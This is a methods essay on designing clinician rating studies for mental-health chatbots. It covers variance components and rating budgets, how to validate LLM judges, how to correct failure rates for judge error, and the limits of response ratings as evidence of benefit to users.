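A team that can afford 300 clinician ratings could have one psychologist score 300 responses, ten psychologists score the same 30, or something in between. These designs cost roughly the same but differ a lot in precision. Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, lets a team compare them in advance. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, describes two steps, starting with a generalisability study (G-study), which estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from each source, such as prompts or raters. A decision study (D-study) then uses those estimates to predict the error of designs that nobody has run.

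### The error of an average score

Suppose every rater scores one response to every prompt. A score can differ from the overall average because that response was better or worse than most (prompt variance), because the rater is stricter or more lenient than most (rater variance), or for any other reason, such as the rater's reaction to that particular response (residual variance). The mean of all the scores then has this error:

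error variance = prompt variance ÷ prompts + rater variance ÷ raters + residual variance ÷ (prompts × raters)

The standard error is the square root of this variance, and the 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error. Differences between responses counted as signal in the reliability formula, but here they count as error because the team wants to estimate the chatbot's average over all prompts of this kind and has tested only some of them.

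If a five-point empathy scale has a prompt variance of 0.20, a rater variance of 0.15 and a residual variance of 0.45, the error variance for one rater and 30 prompts is 0.20 ÷ 30 + 0.15 + 0.45 ÷ 30 = 0.172, so the standard error is 0.41. With 300 prompts the standard error is still 0.39, because adding prompts does not reduce the rater variance. The last column of the table shows the same designs for raters who differ much less in severity.

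| Raters | Prompts | Standard error, rater variance 0.15 | Standard error, rater variance 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 300 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

Every design with 300 ratings has the same residual term, 0.45 ÷ 300, so changing the split only trades prompt error against rater error. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which happens when the ratio of prompts to raters equals the ratio of prompt variance to rater variance. In the first case, the best split is 20 prompts and 15 raters, but its standard error of 0.147 is barely lower than the 0.152 for 30 prompts and 10 raters. A team can therefore settle for a split near the optimum, as long as it avoids the designs at the top of the table.

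Either column could be realistic. The three psychiatrists' average scores imply a rater variance of about 0.04 for active listening, 0.39 for empathy and 0.82 for boundaries, although three people give only a rough estimate. At 0.39, one psychiatrist's mean empathy score would have a margin of at least ±1.2 points, however many responses they read. A rater variance of 0.02 is about 3% of the total variance, close to the 2.4% that differences in physicians' leniency contributed when they judged specific yes-or-no criteria. At that level, three raters do as well as ten, so spending time on a clearer rubric can greatly reduce the number of raters needed.

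An ordinary confidence interval, calculated from the spread of one rater's scores, omits the middle term. With a rater variance of 0.15, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true mean about 51% of the time with 30 prompts and 18% of the time with 300. The larger study gives a slightly more accurate estimate but a much more misleading interval, because adding prompts narrows the interval without reducing the rater's error.

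In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found the same pattern in simulations of automated scoring. Messing also analysed 141 chatbot responses from a safety benchmark, using three language models as judges. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the error variance in the average score. Going from one judge and one prompt wording to three of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost of one judge and one wording.

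### Sharing out the prompts

Raters can each score different prompts. If ten raters each score a different 30, the study covers 300 prompts for the same 300 ratings, and the standard error falls from 0.15 to 0.13. The drawback is that no response has two scores, so the team can't calculate agreement or tell a harsh rater from one who happened to get bad responses.

A compromise is to give all ten raters the same 10 prompts and each rater another 20 of their own. The study then covers 210 prompts, and if each prompt counts equally in the mean, the standard error is still 0.13. The shared prompts make it possible to measure how much the raters disagree, with almost no loss of precision.

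### Repeating a prompt or adding a new one

When a team collects one response per prompt, the prompt variance mixes two things. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates data noise, which comes from testing only some of the possible questions, from prediction noise, which comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. The two add up:

total variance = variance between the prompts' average scores + average variance among responses to the same prompt

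Suppose 0.14 of the 0.20 comes from the prompts and 0.06 from the responses, and that ten raters can each read 30 responses. Using 30 different prompts contributes 0.20 ÷ 30 = 0.0067 to the error variance. Using 15 prompts with two responses each contributes 0.14 ÷ 15 + 0.06 ÷ 30 = 0.0113. The error variance is lower with 30 prompts because each new prompt also comes with a new response, which averages out both kinds of noise.

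Messing tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models whose answer key makes the error measurable. With the same budget, asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan based on variance components.

Repeats are still worth their cost when the question is about one particular message or when a team has run out of realistic prompts.

### Comparing two chatbots

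When the same raters score two chatbots' responses to the same prompts, the raters' severity cancels out of the difference, and so does the general difficulty of each prompt. What remains is:

error variance of the difference = 2 × [prompt-by-chatbot variance ÷ prompts + rater-by-chatbot variance ÷ raters + residual variance ÷ (prompts × raters)]

The first term covers prompts that suit one chatbot better than the other, and the second covers raters who prefer one chatbot's style. The residual here is what remains after removing both.

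*Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data* (He, Bhasuran and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of rater severity cancelling out when two models are compared. GPT-4o and the small model LLaMA 3.2 wrote questions for patients to ask about their laboratory results, and three family physicians scored the questions for clinical appropriateness. The physicians' averages ranged from 3.02 to 4.67 for GPT-4o and from 3.37 to 4.82 for LLaMA, a spread of about a point and a half for each model, but all three physicians tended to favour LLaMA. Any one of them alone would have ranked the models reasonably well but given a poor estimate of their absolute scores.

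That reassurance no longer holds if raters differ in how they react to each chatbot's style. With a rater-by-chatbot variance of 0.05, one rater's comparison of two chatbots has a standard error of at least √(2 × 0.05) = 0.32, however many prompts the team adds. Ten raters would lower that minimum to 0.10.

### Majority labels and the spread of opinion

Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology have used simulations to study how many people should label each item in a test set. They recommend anywhere from one to well over a hundred people per item, depending on what the labels are for.

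In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) fitted a simulator to five sets of human labels on questions such as whether a comment was toxic or a chatbot conversation was safe. They used it to generate labels for simulated people and two simulated models. Model A's labels followed the same distribution as the people's, and they mixed random noise into model B's, so A was better by design. They varied the total number of labels from 100 to 50,000 and the number per item from 1 to 500, and looked for the smallest total that showed A to be better at p < 0.05.

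The table gives the results when 30% of model B's distribution was noise. I calculated the approximate number of items from the published totals.

| Labels | Best design for matching the majority label | Best design for matching the spread of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 items × 1 label | 8 items × 120 labels |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 × 1 | 6 × 80 |
| Offensive content | 1,250 × 2 | 7 × 140 |
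| Job tweets, first question | 250 × 1 | 6 × 40 |
| Job tweets, third question | 5 × 100 | 1 × 240 |

Suppose 90% of clinicians would call a response safe. One clinician gives the majority verdict nine times out of ten, so a second opinion usually adds nothing and the money is better spent on rating another response. But one verdict isn't enough to distinguish this response from one that only 60% would call safe, and the difference could matter a great deal if the other 40% see a danger to a suicidal user. Estimating the 60% figure takes many raters, because the standard error is about 15 percentage points with 10 raters and 5 points with 100.

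Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, ran similar simulations for rating scales, using seven datasets. One measure was the distance between each model's average score for an item and the human average. With 1,000 items, this measure needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings. A second measure counted only which model came closer to the human average on each item. They conclude that adding items helps this second measure more than adding raters, but their tables support this only in part. When the gap between the models was large, the second measure needed fewer raters per item than the first in five of the seven datasets. When the gap was smaller, the best design in their tables usually had 100 raters per item for both measures.

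Korn and Welty (2026) write in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research, that around 1,000 labels can be enough if a team splits them well. This holds for the fairly large gap in the table above. In Homan and colleagues' simulations with a smaller gap, the first measure needed between 2,000 and 100,000 ratings, depending on the dataset.

Both sets of simulations also treat the labels on different items as independent, as if no rater ever labelled two items. In May 2026, some of the same researchers dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026). They resampled real labels both with and without keeping track of which rater gave each one.

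For the chatbot conversations, 123 people had each labelled all 350. Accounting for which person gave each label raised the p-value for majority-label accuracy from 0.019 to 0.045 at a budget of 5,000 labels. When the two models were closer together, F1 needed 50,000 labels instead of 5,000 to reach significance, and accuracy didn't reach it at any budget up to 50,000. For the toxic comments, which people had labelled in batches of 20, the budget needed for accuracy rose from 500 labels to 2,500. Labels from one person reflect that person's habits, so they carry less information than the same number from different people.

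### From crowds to a few clinicians

The May 2026 correction matters most for clinical studies, where the same two or three people usually score everything. The designs in the right-hand column of the table don't transfer to these studies at all. Few teams could recruit 120 psychiatrists, and eight prompts can't represent what people in distress write. So few items are enough in the simulator because it draws all of them from one smooth distribution, which contains no rare emergencies. Pandita and Korn's team acknowledges that it hasn't checked its recommendations against newly collected data, because collecting it would have cost too much.

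The reasoning about majority labels and spread does transfer, since it depends only on how often people disagree. Clinicians can disagree as much as crowds do. In the study of emergency-care questions described earlier, Gerhardinger and colleagues report ICCs between −0.180 and 0.054 for their clinicians, though most ratings were favourable, which may have lowered these figures. Cook, Overgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Patients Using Large Language Models*, had three physicians rate 60 conversations in which GPT played a patient. Single-rating ICCs for the quality scales ranged from 0.08 to 0.40. After estimating the variance components, Cook and colleagues attributed these low values mostly to variation in the model's performance, not to raters' idiosyncrasies. If they are right, adding conversations would help more than adding physicians, which could not have been determined from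 the ICCs alone.

Studies of professional translators are a closer match than crowd data. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations from pools of six or seven translators. They simulated smaller studies and checked how often a repeat would confirm every significant difference between systems. For English to German, this happened about twice as often when the same translator rated every system's version of a text as when versions were assigned freely. For a fixed budget, rating each text once also worked better than rating half as many texts twice.

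This does not support single-rater studies, because Riley and colleagues recommend sharing the work equally among several translators so that no one person's taste decides the result. They also studied only rankings, in which much of the difference in severity between translators cancels out, and they warn that the advice may not suit measuring one system's absolute quality.

Radiology has the most experience of planning studies around a few expensive experts. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, use data from five radiologists who each read two kinds of MRI scan of the aorta, the body's main artery, for 114 patients. They calculate how many patients a new study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in accuracy, measured by the area under the curve (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect):

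| Radiologists | Patients needed | Total readings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | More than 2,000 | More than 12,000 |
| 5 | 213 | 2,130 |
| 6 | 170 | 2,040 |
| 8 | 134 | 2,144 |

The total work hardly changes between five and eight radiologists, but it becomes impractical with three. The calculation uses how much the better scan varies from one radiologist to another, which corresponds to the rater-by-chatbot variance. It leaves out the radiologists' overall differences in accuracy because these cancel in the comparison.

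Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for any claim about readers in general. With fewer, they advise treating the readers as fixed and limiting the conclusion to those people. If the readers are treated as fixed, a study with five radiologists would need only 126 patients, but it would no longer show what other radiologists would find. These numbers won't apply to empathy scores, but the steep rise in the number of patients needed with fewer than four or five readers is a reason for caution with any panel of two or three raters.

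### Planning a study

The first decision is what the study will claim, because that determines which terms belong in the formula. A claim about a chatbot's average quality needs all three terms, while a comparison of chatbots needs the version of the formula for differences. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. Regression checks concern only a fixed set of prompts, so they can leave out the prompt term.

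Next comes a pilot in which every rater scores every response. Suppose five clinicians score responses to 20 prompts, and the analysis of variance gives mean squares of 1.45 for prompts, 3.45 for raters and 0.45 for the residual. The components are:

- residual variance = 0.45
- prompt variance = (1.45 − 0.45) ÷ 5 raters = 0.20
- rater variance = (3.45 − 0.45) ÷ 20 prompts = 0.15

The last figure is very uncertain because it comes from only five people, and its 95% interval is about 0.04 to 1.4. Kishore's simulated example has the same problem, with a variance between three models of 0.077 and an interval of 0.020 to 4.136. If the team spreads the same 100 pilot ratings across ten clinicians and ten prompts, the interval for a rater variance of 0.15 narrows to about 0.05 to 0.60. A pilot should therefore have more raters and fewer prompts than seems natural. Even rough pilot estimates can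 be useful for choosing a design. In one of Messing's tests, a small pilot led to broadly the same recommendations as a run eight times larger, though the raters were language models.

The team can then list the designs it could staff and calculate the standard error of each, once with the estimated rater variance and once with a pessimistic one. The budget should also include training time. Suppose a team has 60 clinician-hours, each rater needs two hours of training, and scoring ten responses takes an hour. Three raters could score 180 prompts each, with a standard error of 0.23, and ten could score 40 each, with a standard error of 0.15. The larger panel is clearly better, even though it needs 14 more hours of training.

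A design that estimates average scores well can be poor at estimating how often responses are unsafe. A set of 20 prompts might measure mean empathy well, but even if none of the responses is unsafe, it can't rule out an unsafe rate of 14%. It often makes sense to have every rater score a small set of prompts and to divide a much larger set of high-risk prompts among the raters, with the targeted second-rater checks described earlier.

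Finally, the team should preregister the design by filing it publicly before the main ratings begin. The plan should give the numbers of prompts, responses and raters, who scores what, the assumed variance components and the standard error they imply. It should also name the analysis. A mixed-effects model suits most of these designs because it can include separate terms for prompts and raters. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* used mixed-effects models to compare a chatbot's answers with clinicians'. If the team used pilot responses to revise the rubric, it should exclude them from the main analysis. The plan should also say what the team will do if the raters differ more than the pilot suggested, such as recruiting two more clinicians or limiting the claim to the ones who took part. The team should decide this before seeing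 the chatbot's average, because a flattering result may make the extra clinicians seem unnecessary.

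## Using a language model as an additional rater

A psychologist who can't recruit a second human rater can ask a language model to score the same responses with the same rubric. This takes minutes, costs little, and gives the study a second set of scores. Researchers call a model used this way an LLM judge.

A language model can score many more responses than a clinical panel can. For *K-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots in high-risk mental health conversations, six clinicians rated 151 transcripts, with at least three ratings for each. They filled in 51,146 boxes on the rating form, or about 107 per reading. GPT-4o then scored all 151 transcripts, and it could score thousands more. Chatbots may do worst in long conversations, and few teams can pay clinicians to read many of them. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to score real users' health conversations from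 four countries. A model also doesn't get tired, and a fixed version applies the same instructions to every response.

To count as a second rater, a language-model judge needs three separate properties: its scores must be repeatable, match those of an expert panel, and rank better responses above worse ones. A judge that gives every response a 5 is perfectly repeatable, and its average may be close to the panel's if most responses are good, but its scores don't distinguish better responses from worse ones.

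### Eighteen counselling sessions and four judges

Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, measured all three properties on the same material. In April 2024 they had language models play both sides of 18 counselling sessions in Japanese, each about a problem at work. Six simulated clients each talked to three simulated counsellors:

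- GPT-4-turbo, told only to be supportive and encouraging
- GPT-4-turbo with a structured prompt, which required two reflections before each question
- Claude 3 Opus with the same structured prompt

Fifteen counselling experts rated the sessions from 1 to 5 without knowing which counsellor was which. They scored overall quality, empathy, partnership and two skills from motivational interviewing: drawing out the client's own reasons for change, and responding well to the client's arguments against it. In June and July 2026, four judges scored every session three times on the same scales. These are the results for overall quality:

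| Rater | GPT-4-turbo, minimal prompt | GPT-4-turbo, structured prompt | Average gap from experts, all 18 sessions | Run-to-run ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.39 | 3.22 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 | +1.53 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 | +1.93 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 | +1.17 | 0.82 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 | +1.37 | 0.81 |

All four language-model judges scored overall quality more than a point higher than the experts did. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 also rated the minimal prompt above the structured one, the opposite of the experts' ranking, even though Fable 5 was among the most repeatable judges.

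The judges did better on narrower questions. On empathy, partnership and drawing out reasons for change, all four judges gave the minimal prompt the lowest average score, as the experts did. Claude Opus 4.8 was within a tenth of a point of the experts' average on the last two. The judges' written reasons suggest why they did worse on overall quality. They often praised a respectful tone, clear structure and quick planning in sessions where the emotional reflection was shallow.

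Run-to-run ICCs ranged from 0.33 to 0.96 across all measures. For empathy they were 0.84 to 0.93, while the experts' single-rater ICC was 0.20. These figures don't show that a judge is more reliable than an expert, because run-to-run ICCs measure the consistency of one judge's repeated scores (intra-rater reliability), while the experts' ICC measures agreement between different raters (inter-rater reliability). A judge can also score consistently across runs while distinguishing little between sessions. GPT-5.5's run-to-run ICC for empathy was 0.92, but it gave exactly 4 to all 12 structured-prompt sessions on every run.

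The expert scores also warrant some caution. The average-measure ICC for empathy was 0.79 for a panel of 15, but each session had only 8 to 10 ratings, and the raters differed between clients. Kiuchi and colleagues therefore treat 0.79 as a description of an incomplete table of ratings, not as the reliability of the averages they used. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging 8 to 10 raters with a single-rater ICC of 0.20 would give a reliability of about 0.67 to 0.71.

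The experts' single-rater ICC for responding to arguments against change was only 0.03. The simulated clients hardly resisted, so the experts had little to rate and the judges had no reliable standard to match. On overall quality, all four judges erred in the same direction by more than a point, which noise among the experts can't explain. An unusually strict panel could explain part of the error, since the experts came from motivational interviewing circles and had no calibration session.

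### Missed safety problems

Older language-model judges were lenient in the same way, including on safety. In *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), 100 mental health professionals rated answers to 100 questions from a counselling forum. GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and human therapists had each answered every question, and five professionals rated each answer. Nine judges, the newest of them GPT-5, then rated the same answers.

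Most of the judges gave higher scores than the professionals. Every judge gave the lowest possible score for toxicity (harmful, stigmatising or dismissive language), even to answers that professionals had flagged. When asked to pick out problem sentences, most judges found none of the toxic or incorrect ones that at least two professionals had marked.

In a second test, clinicians wrote 120 questions designed to provoke specific failures, such as recommending a medication or speculating about symptoms. The most accurate judge agreed with the professionals 74% of the time on whether a response contained the failure. The published failure rates average about 26%, so a judge that never reported a failure would also have agreed with them about 74% of the time. The best F1 score, which doesn't reward a judge for passing everything, was 0.50.

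Li and colleagues stress that every judge ranked Gemini above GPT-4 for overall quality while the professionals ranked it below. This argument is weaker than the paper's others because the professionals' averages were practically tied, at 3.26 and 3.28.

Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, built a larger comparison called MentalAlign-70k. Three experts with psychiatric training and four judges scored ten responses to each of 1,000 messages on seven qualities. The judges were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2024 or 2025. The study reports both consistency and absolute-agreement ICCs:

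| Quality | Consistency ICC, range over judges | Absolute-agreement ICC, range over judges | Average inflation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.86–0.92 | 0.68–0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Empathy | 0.84–0.91 | 0.29–0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Safety | 0.26–0.69 | 0.12–0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

For empathy, the judges ranked the chatbots almost correctly but scored them all too high. They could help choose the more empathetic of two chatbots, but not determine how many responses deserve a 4.

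Badawi and colleagues averaged each chatbot's scores over the 1,000 messages before computing these ICCs, so each ICC compares nine averages, not single responses. A judge could rank the nine chatbots well and still score individual responses poorly. The low ICCs for safety are also hard to interpret, because the experts' average safety scores ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96 out of 5. With so little spread, even a good judge would have a low ICC. The study gives no reason to trust these judges on safety, but it isn't strong evidence that they score it badly.

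### Other results from 2026

Other studies from 2026 give mixed results. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (November 2026), GPT-5-mini rated 69% of 88 conversations "strong", while two medically trained annotators rated 48% "strong" after settling their disagreements.

Judges can also be too strict. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), the judge scored clinical safety 0.95 points lower than clinicians did on average. The paper calls this a desirable direction for an evaluation standard, which may be true for screening, but a judge that is too strict still gives the wrong failure rate. The paper bases its claim of strong agreement on scores within one point of each other, a standard that a judge can meet while scoring almost a full point too low.

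*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Its judge agreed with the consensus of two senior clinicians, with weighted kappas of 0.78 to 0.86. The team chose the responses to cover the whole range of scores evenly, which tests the judge well but raises kappa above what an ordinary sample would give. The VERA-MH judge described earlier also agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

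*SAFE-Teen* (November 2026) compared two of the newest judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 30 conversations about adolescent mental health, each rated by three clinicians. The clinicians had trouble agreeing on how cautious a chatbot should be. Better models won't remove that difficulty, because a judge can't match a standard that the clinicians don't agree on.

### Several judges are not several raters

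A team with one judge can easily add three more, but extra judges help much less than extra clinicians, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this on a non-clinical labelling task. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The design-effect formula used earlier for related prompts applies here too:

effective number of judges = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

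Even an unlimited number of judges this similar would provide only as much information as about 2.6 independent ones (1 ÷ 0.39). All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested taking the median of several judges as a remedy. The median was not clearly better than the best single judge on any of the paper's seven sets of ratings.

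Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, found much the same in a medical setting. The study deleted the second half of the user's last message from 50 health conversations and gave the shortened conversations to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A good response would notice that something was missing rather than answer with full confidence. The same four models then judged all 200 responses, and two independent clinicians judged 50 of them. All four models approved 31 of those 50, but the stricter clinician rejected 8 of the 31. Unanimous approval from the model judges is therefore only slightly reassuring.

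Judges may also favour responses from their own company's models. GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own responses overconfident, while the other three judges put the figure at 30%. Part of the gap arises because GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge overall. After adjusting for this, Afrasyab estimates that it favoured itself by about 10 percentage points, though with 50 prompts the effect for GPT-5.5 alone could be due to chance. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so much that its ranking of the tools correlated negatively with the specialists' (−0.20). Philipp and colleagues warn that such a bias can distort a comparison even when overall agreement looks high. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a company whose models aren't in the study.

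### Inheriting one clinician's standard

Validating a judge against a single clinician shows only whether it scores as that clinician does. Afrasyab's two clinicians agreed on 74% of the 50 responses (kappa 0.47). The stricter one approved 52% and the more lenient one 70%. Grok approved 66%, so it was 14 points too lenient judged against the stricter clinician and 4 points too strict judged against the more lenient one.

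The share of overconfident responses that each model caught also depended on which clinician's ratings were used. The stricter clinician rated 24 responses overconfident, of which GPT-5.5 caught 7 and Grok caught 15. The more lenient clinician rated 15 overconfident, of which GPT-5.5 caught 6 and Grok caught 10.

If the psychologist in a single-rater study adjusts the judge model's instructions until its scores match their own, the paper can report a high kappa. But the model's scores will then reflect the psychologist's leniency and dislikes as well as their clinical knowledge. The agreement is about as informative as having the psychologist rescore the responses a month later, and it can't show that a colleague would agree.

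### Validating a judge

A validation needs responses that several clinicians have scored and that nobody used to write the rubric or tune the judge. A workable procedure is:

1. **State the use.** Ranking chatbots needs consistent scores, estimating a failure rate needs known error rates, and screening needs a judge that misses very little.
2. **Tune on one set of responses and test on another.** Before the test, the team fixes the model version, the instructions and the settings.
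3. **Have at least three clinicians score the test set independently.** They shouldn't see the judge's verdicts first. The clinicians in *SAFE-Teen* recorded their ratings before seeing the automated result, whereas in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a non-clinical study, the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which pulls people towards it.
4. **Include enough failures.** In *MedCaseAgent* (2026), the judge and the clinicians passed all 30 outputs on hallucination. Agreement was perfect, but with no failures in the set, it can't show that the judge would catch one.
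5. **Compare the judge with each clinician separately, and then add it to the panel as one more rater.** *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a psychiatric benchmark, did the second of these with 149 responses and three annotators. If the judge belongs on the panel, agreement should hardly fall when it joins.
6. **Report every criterion and every chatbot separately.** *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. Kumar and colleagues' judges likewise did well on most aspects of empathy and badly on whether a reply dismissed someone's feelings.
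7. **Run the judge several times**, and repeat the whole check whenever the model changes.

Two shortcuts make a judge look better than it is. The first is to count the judge as correct if it matches any of the clinicians. In the cancer study, the two annotators agreed with each other on the accuracy of evidence 60% of the time, and the judge agreed with one of them 65% of the time and the other 63%. With two chances to be right, it matched at least one of them 81% of the time. The second is to keep only the cases on which the experts were unanimous, as *MentalHospital* (2026) did when testing its psychiatric judge. That removes the hard cases, where a second opinion matters most.

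### Correcting a failure rate for the judge's errors

Once a team knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the failure rate. The judge's flags come from two sources, real failures that it detects and good responses that it wrongly flags:

judged rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (judged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

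Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges and gives a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in the two error rates.

Suppose a judge flags 120 of 1,000 responses as unsafe. On a validation set, it flags 35 of the 50 responses that clinicians call unsafe (70%) and 12 of the 150 they call safe (8%). The corrected rate of unsafe responses is (0.12 − 0.08) ÷ (0.70 − 0.08), or 6.5%. The judge overstates the failure rate even though it misses 30% of unsafe responses, because safe responses are so much more common that the ones it wrongly flags outnumber the unsafe ones it misses.

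The interval around the corrected estimate of 6.5% runs from 0% to 13.5%. An ordinary interval around the raw 12% would run from about 10% to 14%, which is much narrower but excludes the corrected estimate. Having the judge score 10,000 responses would barely narrow the corrected interval, since most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the false-alarm rate on only 150 safe responses. With 600 safe responses in the validation set, the margin would fall from about 8 points to 5. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labelled responses keep the interval under 10 points, but the corrected rate there is zero, so the interval is cut off on one side.

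The correction can go wrong in several ways:

- **The validation failures are too easy.** If the 50 unsafe responses were blatant ones written for the test, the judge may detect only 50% of real failures. The corrected rate would then be 9.5%, not 6.5%.
- **The team checks mainly what the judge flagged.** The author who reviewed the conversations in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* could identify a concrete problem in all 128 that the judge had labelled high-risk. This suggests few false alarms but says nothing about dangerous conversations that the judge passed. Detection rates need clinicians to read responses that the judge approved.
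- **The judge is barely better than chance.** The formula divides by the gap between the detection and false-alarm rates, so when the gap is 0.1, any error in the top line grows tenfold.
- **There are too few labels.** In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one error rate rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.
- **The judge flags nothing.** *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that a judged rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate without separate human data.

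Comparing two chatbots is riskier still. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the same judge can be much better at marking one model's answers than another's. On biology exam questions, the gap between one judge's two rates was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Applying one set of error rates to both models could make the worse model appear better with high confidence. The safe course is to validate the judge on responses from each chatbot.

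Fiedler also tested an alternative, PPI++, which starts from the clinicians' failure rate in the labelled subset and adjusts it for any difference between the judge's rate there and its rate on the full set. In simulations, PPI++ worked better with poor judges. But Lee and colleagues show that such methods can be biased when the subset has a different mix of responses from the full set, which happens if a team deliberately adds extra failures.

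Lee and colleagues assume that someone has already resolved any disagreements between clinicians, and no formula can do that. GPT-5.5 flagged 16% of Afrasyab's 50 responses as overconfident. The correction raises this to 48% with the stricter clinician's labels and to 30% with the more lenient clinician's. A team should publish both figures, because choosing between them is a clinical decision.

### What this means for a lone rater

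Validating a language-model judge takes several clinicians, which a study with a single psychologist doesn't have. A validated judge can help a small panel cover thousands of responses, but it can't replace the panel. For 30 responses, it would be quicker to have a second clinician read them all.

The psychologist can still use an unvalidated model judge to choose responses to reread. If it flags a response that the psychologist passed, a second look takes a minute and may reveal a missing crisis number or a dangerous instruction. The paper should then say that a model suggested the rereading, give the scores from before and after, and report no figure for inter-rater reliability.

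## From ratings of responses to effects on users

Even when a panel of clinicians agrees closely, its scores only show how a response looks to clinicians. Papers often go further and conclude that a chatbot supports people in distress, or at least doesn't harm them. That conclusion needs four more assumptions:

- The person who sent the message would judge the response much as the clinicians did.
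- A chatbot that answers one message well will also do well over a whole conversation.
- Real users write and react like the fictional ones in the test.
- People who receive good-looking responses end up better off.

### The Reddit study

The best-known comparison of this kind used only clinicians' judgement as evidence. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, randomly drew 195 questions that physicians had answered on Reddit's r/AskDocs forum and put them to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. Three health professionals from a team of five compared each pair of answers without knowing who had written which, and preferred the chatbot's in 78.6% of 585 comparisons. The average of the three raters' empathy scores was at least 4 out of 5, labelled "empathetic", for 45.1% of the chatbot's answers and 4.6%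 of the physicians'.

The paper reports no kappa, ICC or other agreement statistic. Ayers and colleagues argue that averaging suits a subjective judgement and that the confidence intervals reflect disagreement. This is only partly true, because a habit that all the raters share, such as mistaking length for care, doesn't widen an interval. The interval around the 78.6% preference for the chatbot (75.0% to 81.8%) is about what the standard formula gives for 585 independent verdicts, although the verdicts came from five raters, all co-authors, judging 195 pairs. Counting only the pairs as independent would widen the interval to roughly 73% to 84%, which still leaves the chatbot well ahead.

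The most common objection is that the chatbot's answers were longer. They averaged 211 words, compared with 52 for the physicians' answers, and a July 2026 article in Quartz attributes the chatbot's advantage to this difference. Ayers and colleagues found that raters still preferred the chatbot 62.0% of the time when the physician's answer was among the longest quarter of physicians' answers. But that quarter starts at about 62 words, while the middle half of the chatbot's answers ran from 168 to 245, so this check did not compare answers of similar length.

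Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024), in *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, tried to control for length, and their six oncology physicians also rated chatbots as more empathetic. The control seems to have worked poorly. In a later analysis of 100 of the questions, answers from the chatbot Claude averaged 192 words, compared with 100 for the physicians' answers. Longer answers don't always do better. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), a study of advice about medicines, ChatGPT wrote more than twice as much as the physicians and still did worse. The three evaluators in that study also recognised at least 98.6% of its answers as AI-written, so they were effectively not blinded.

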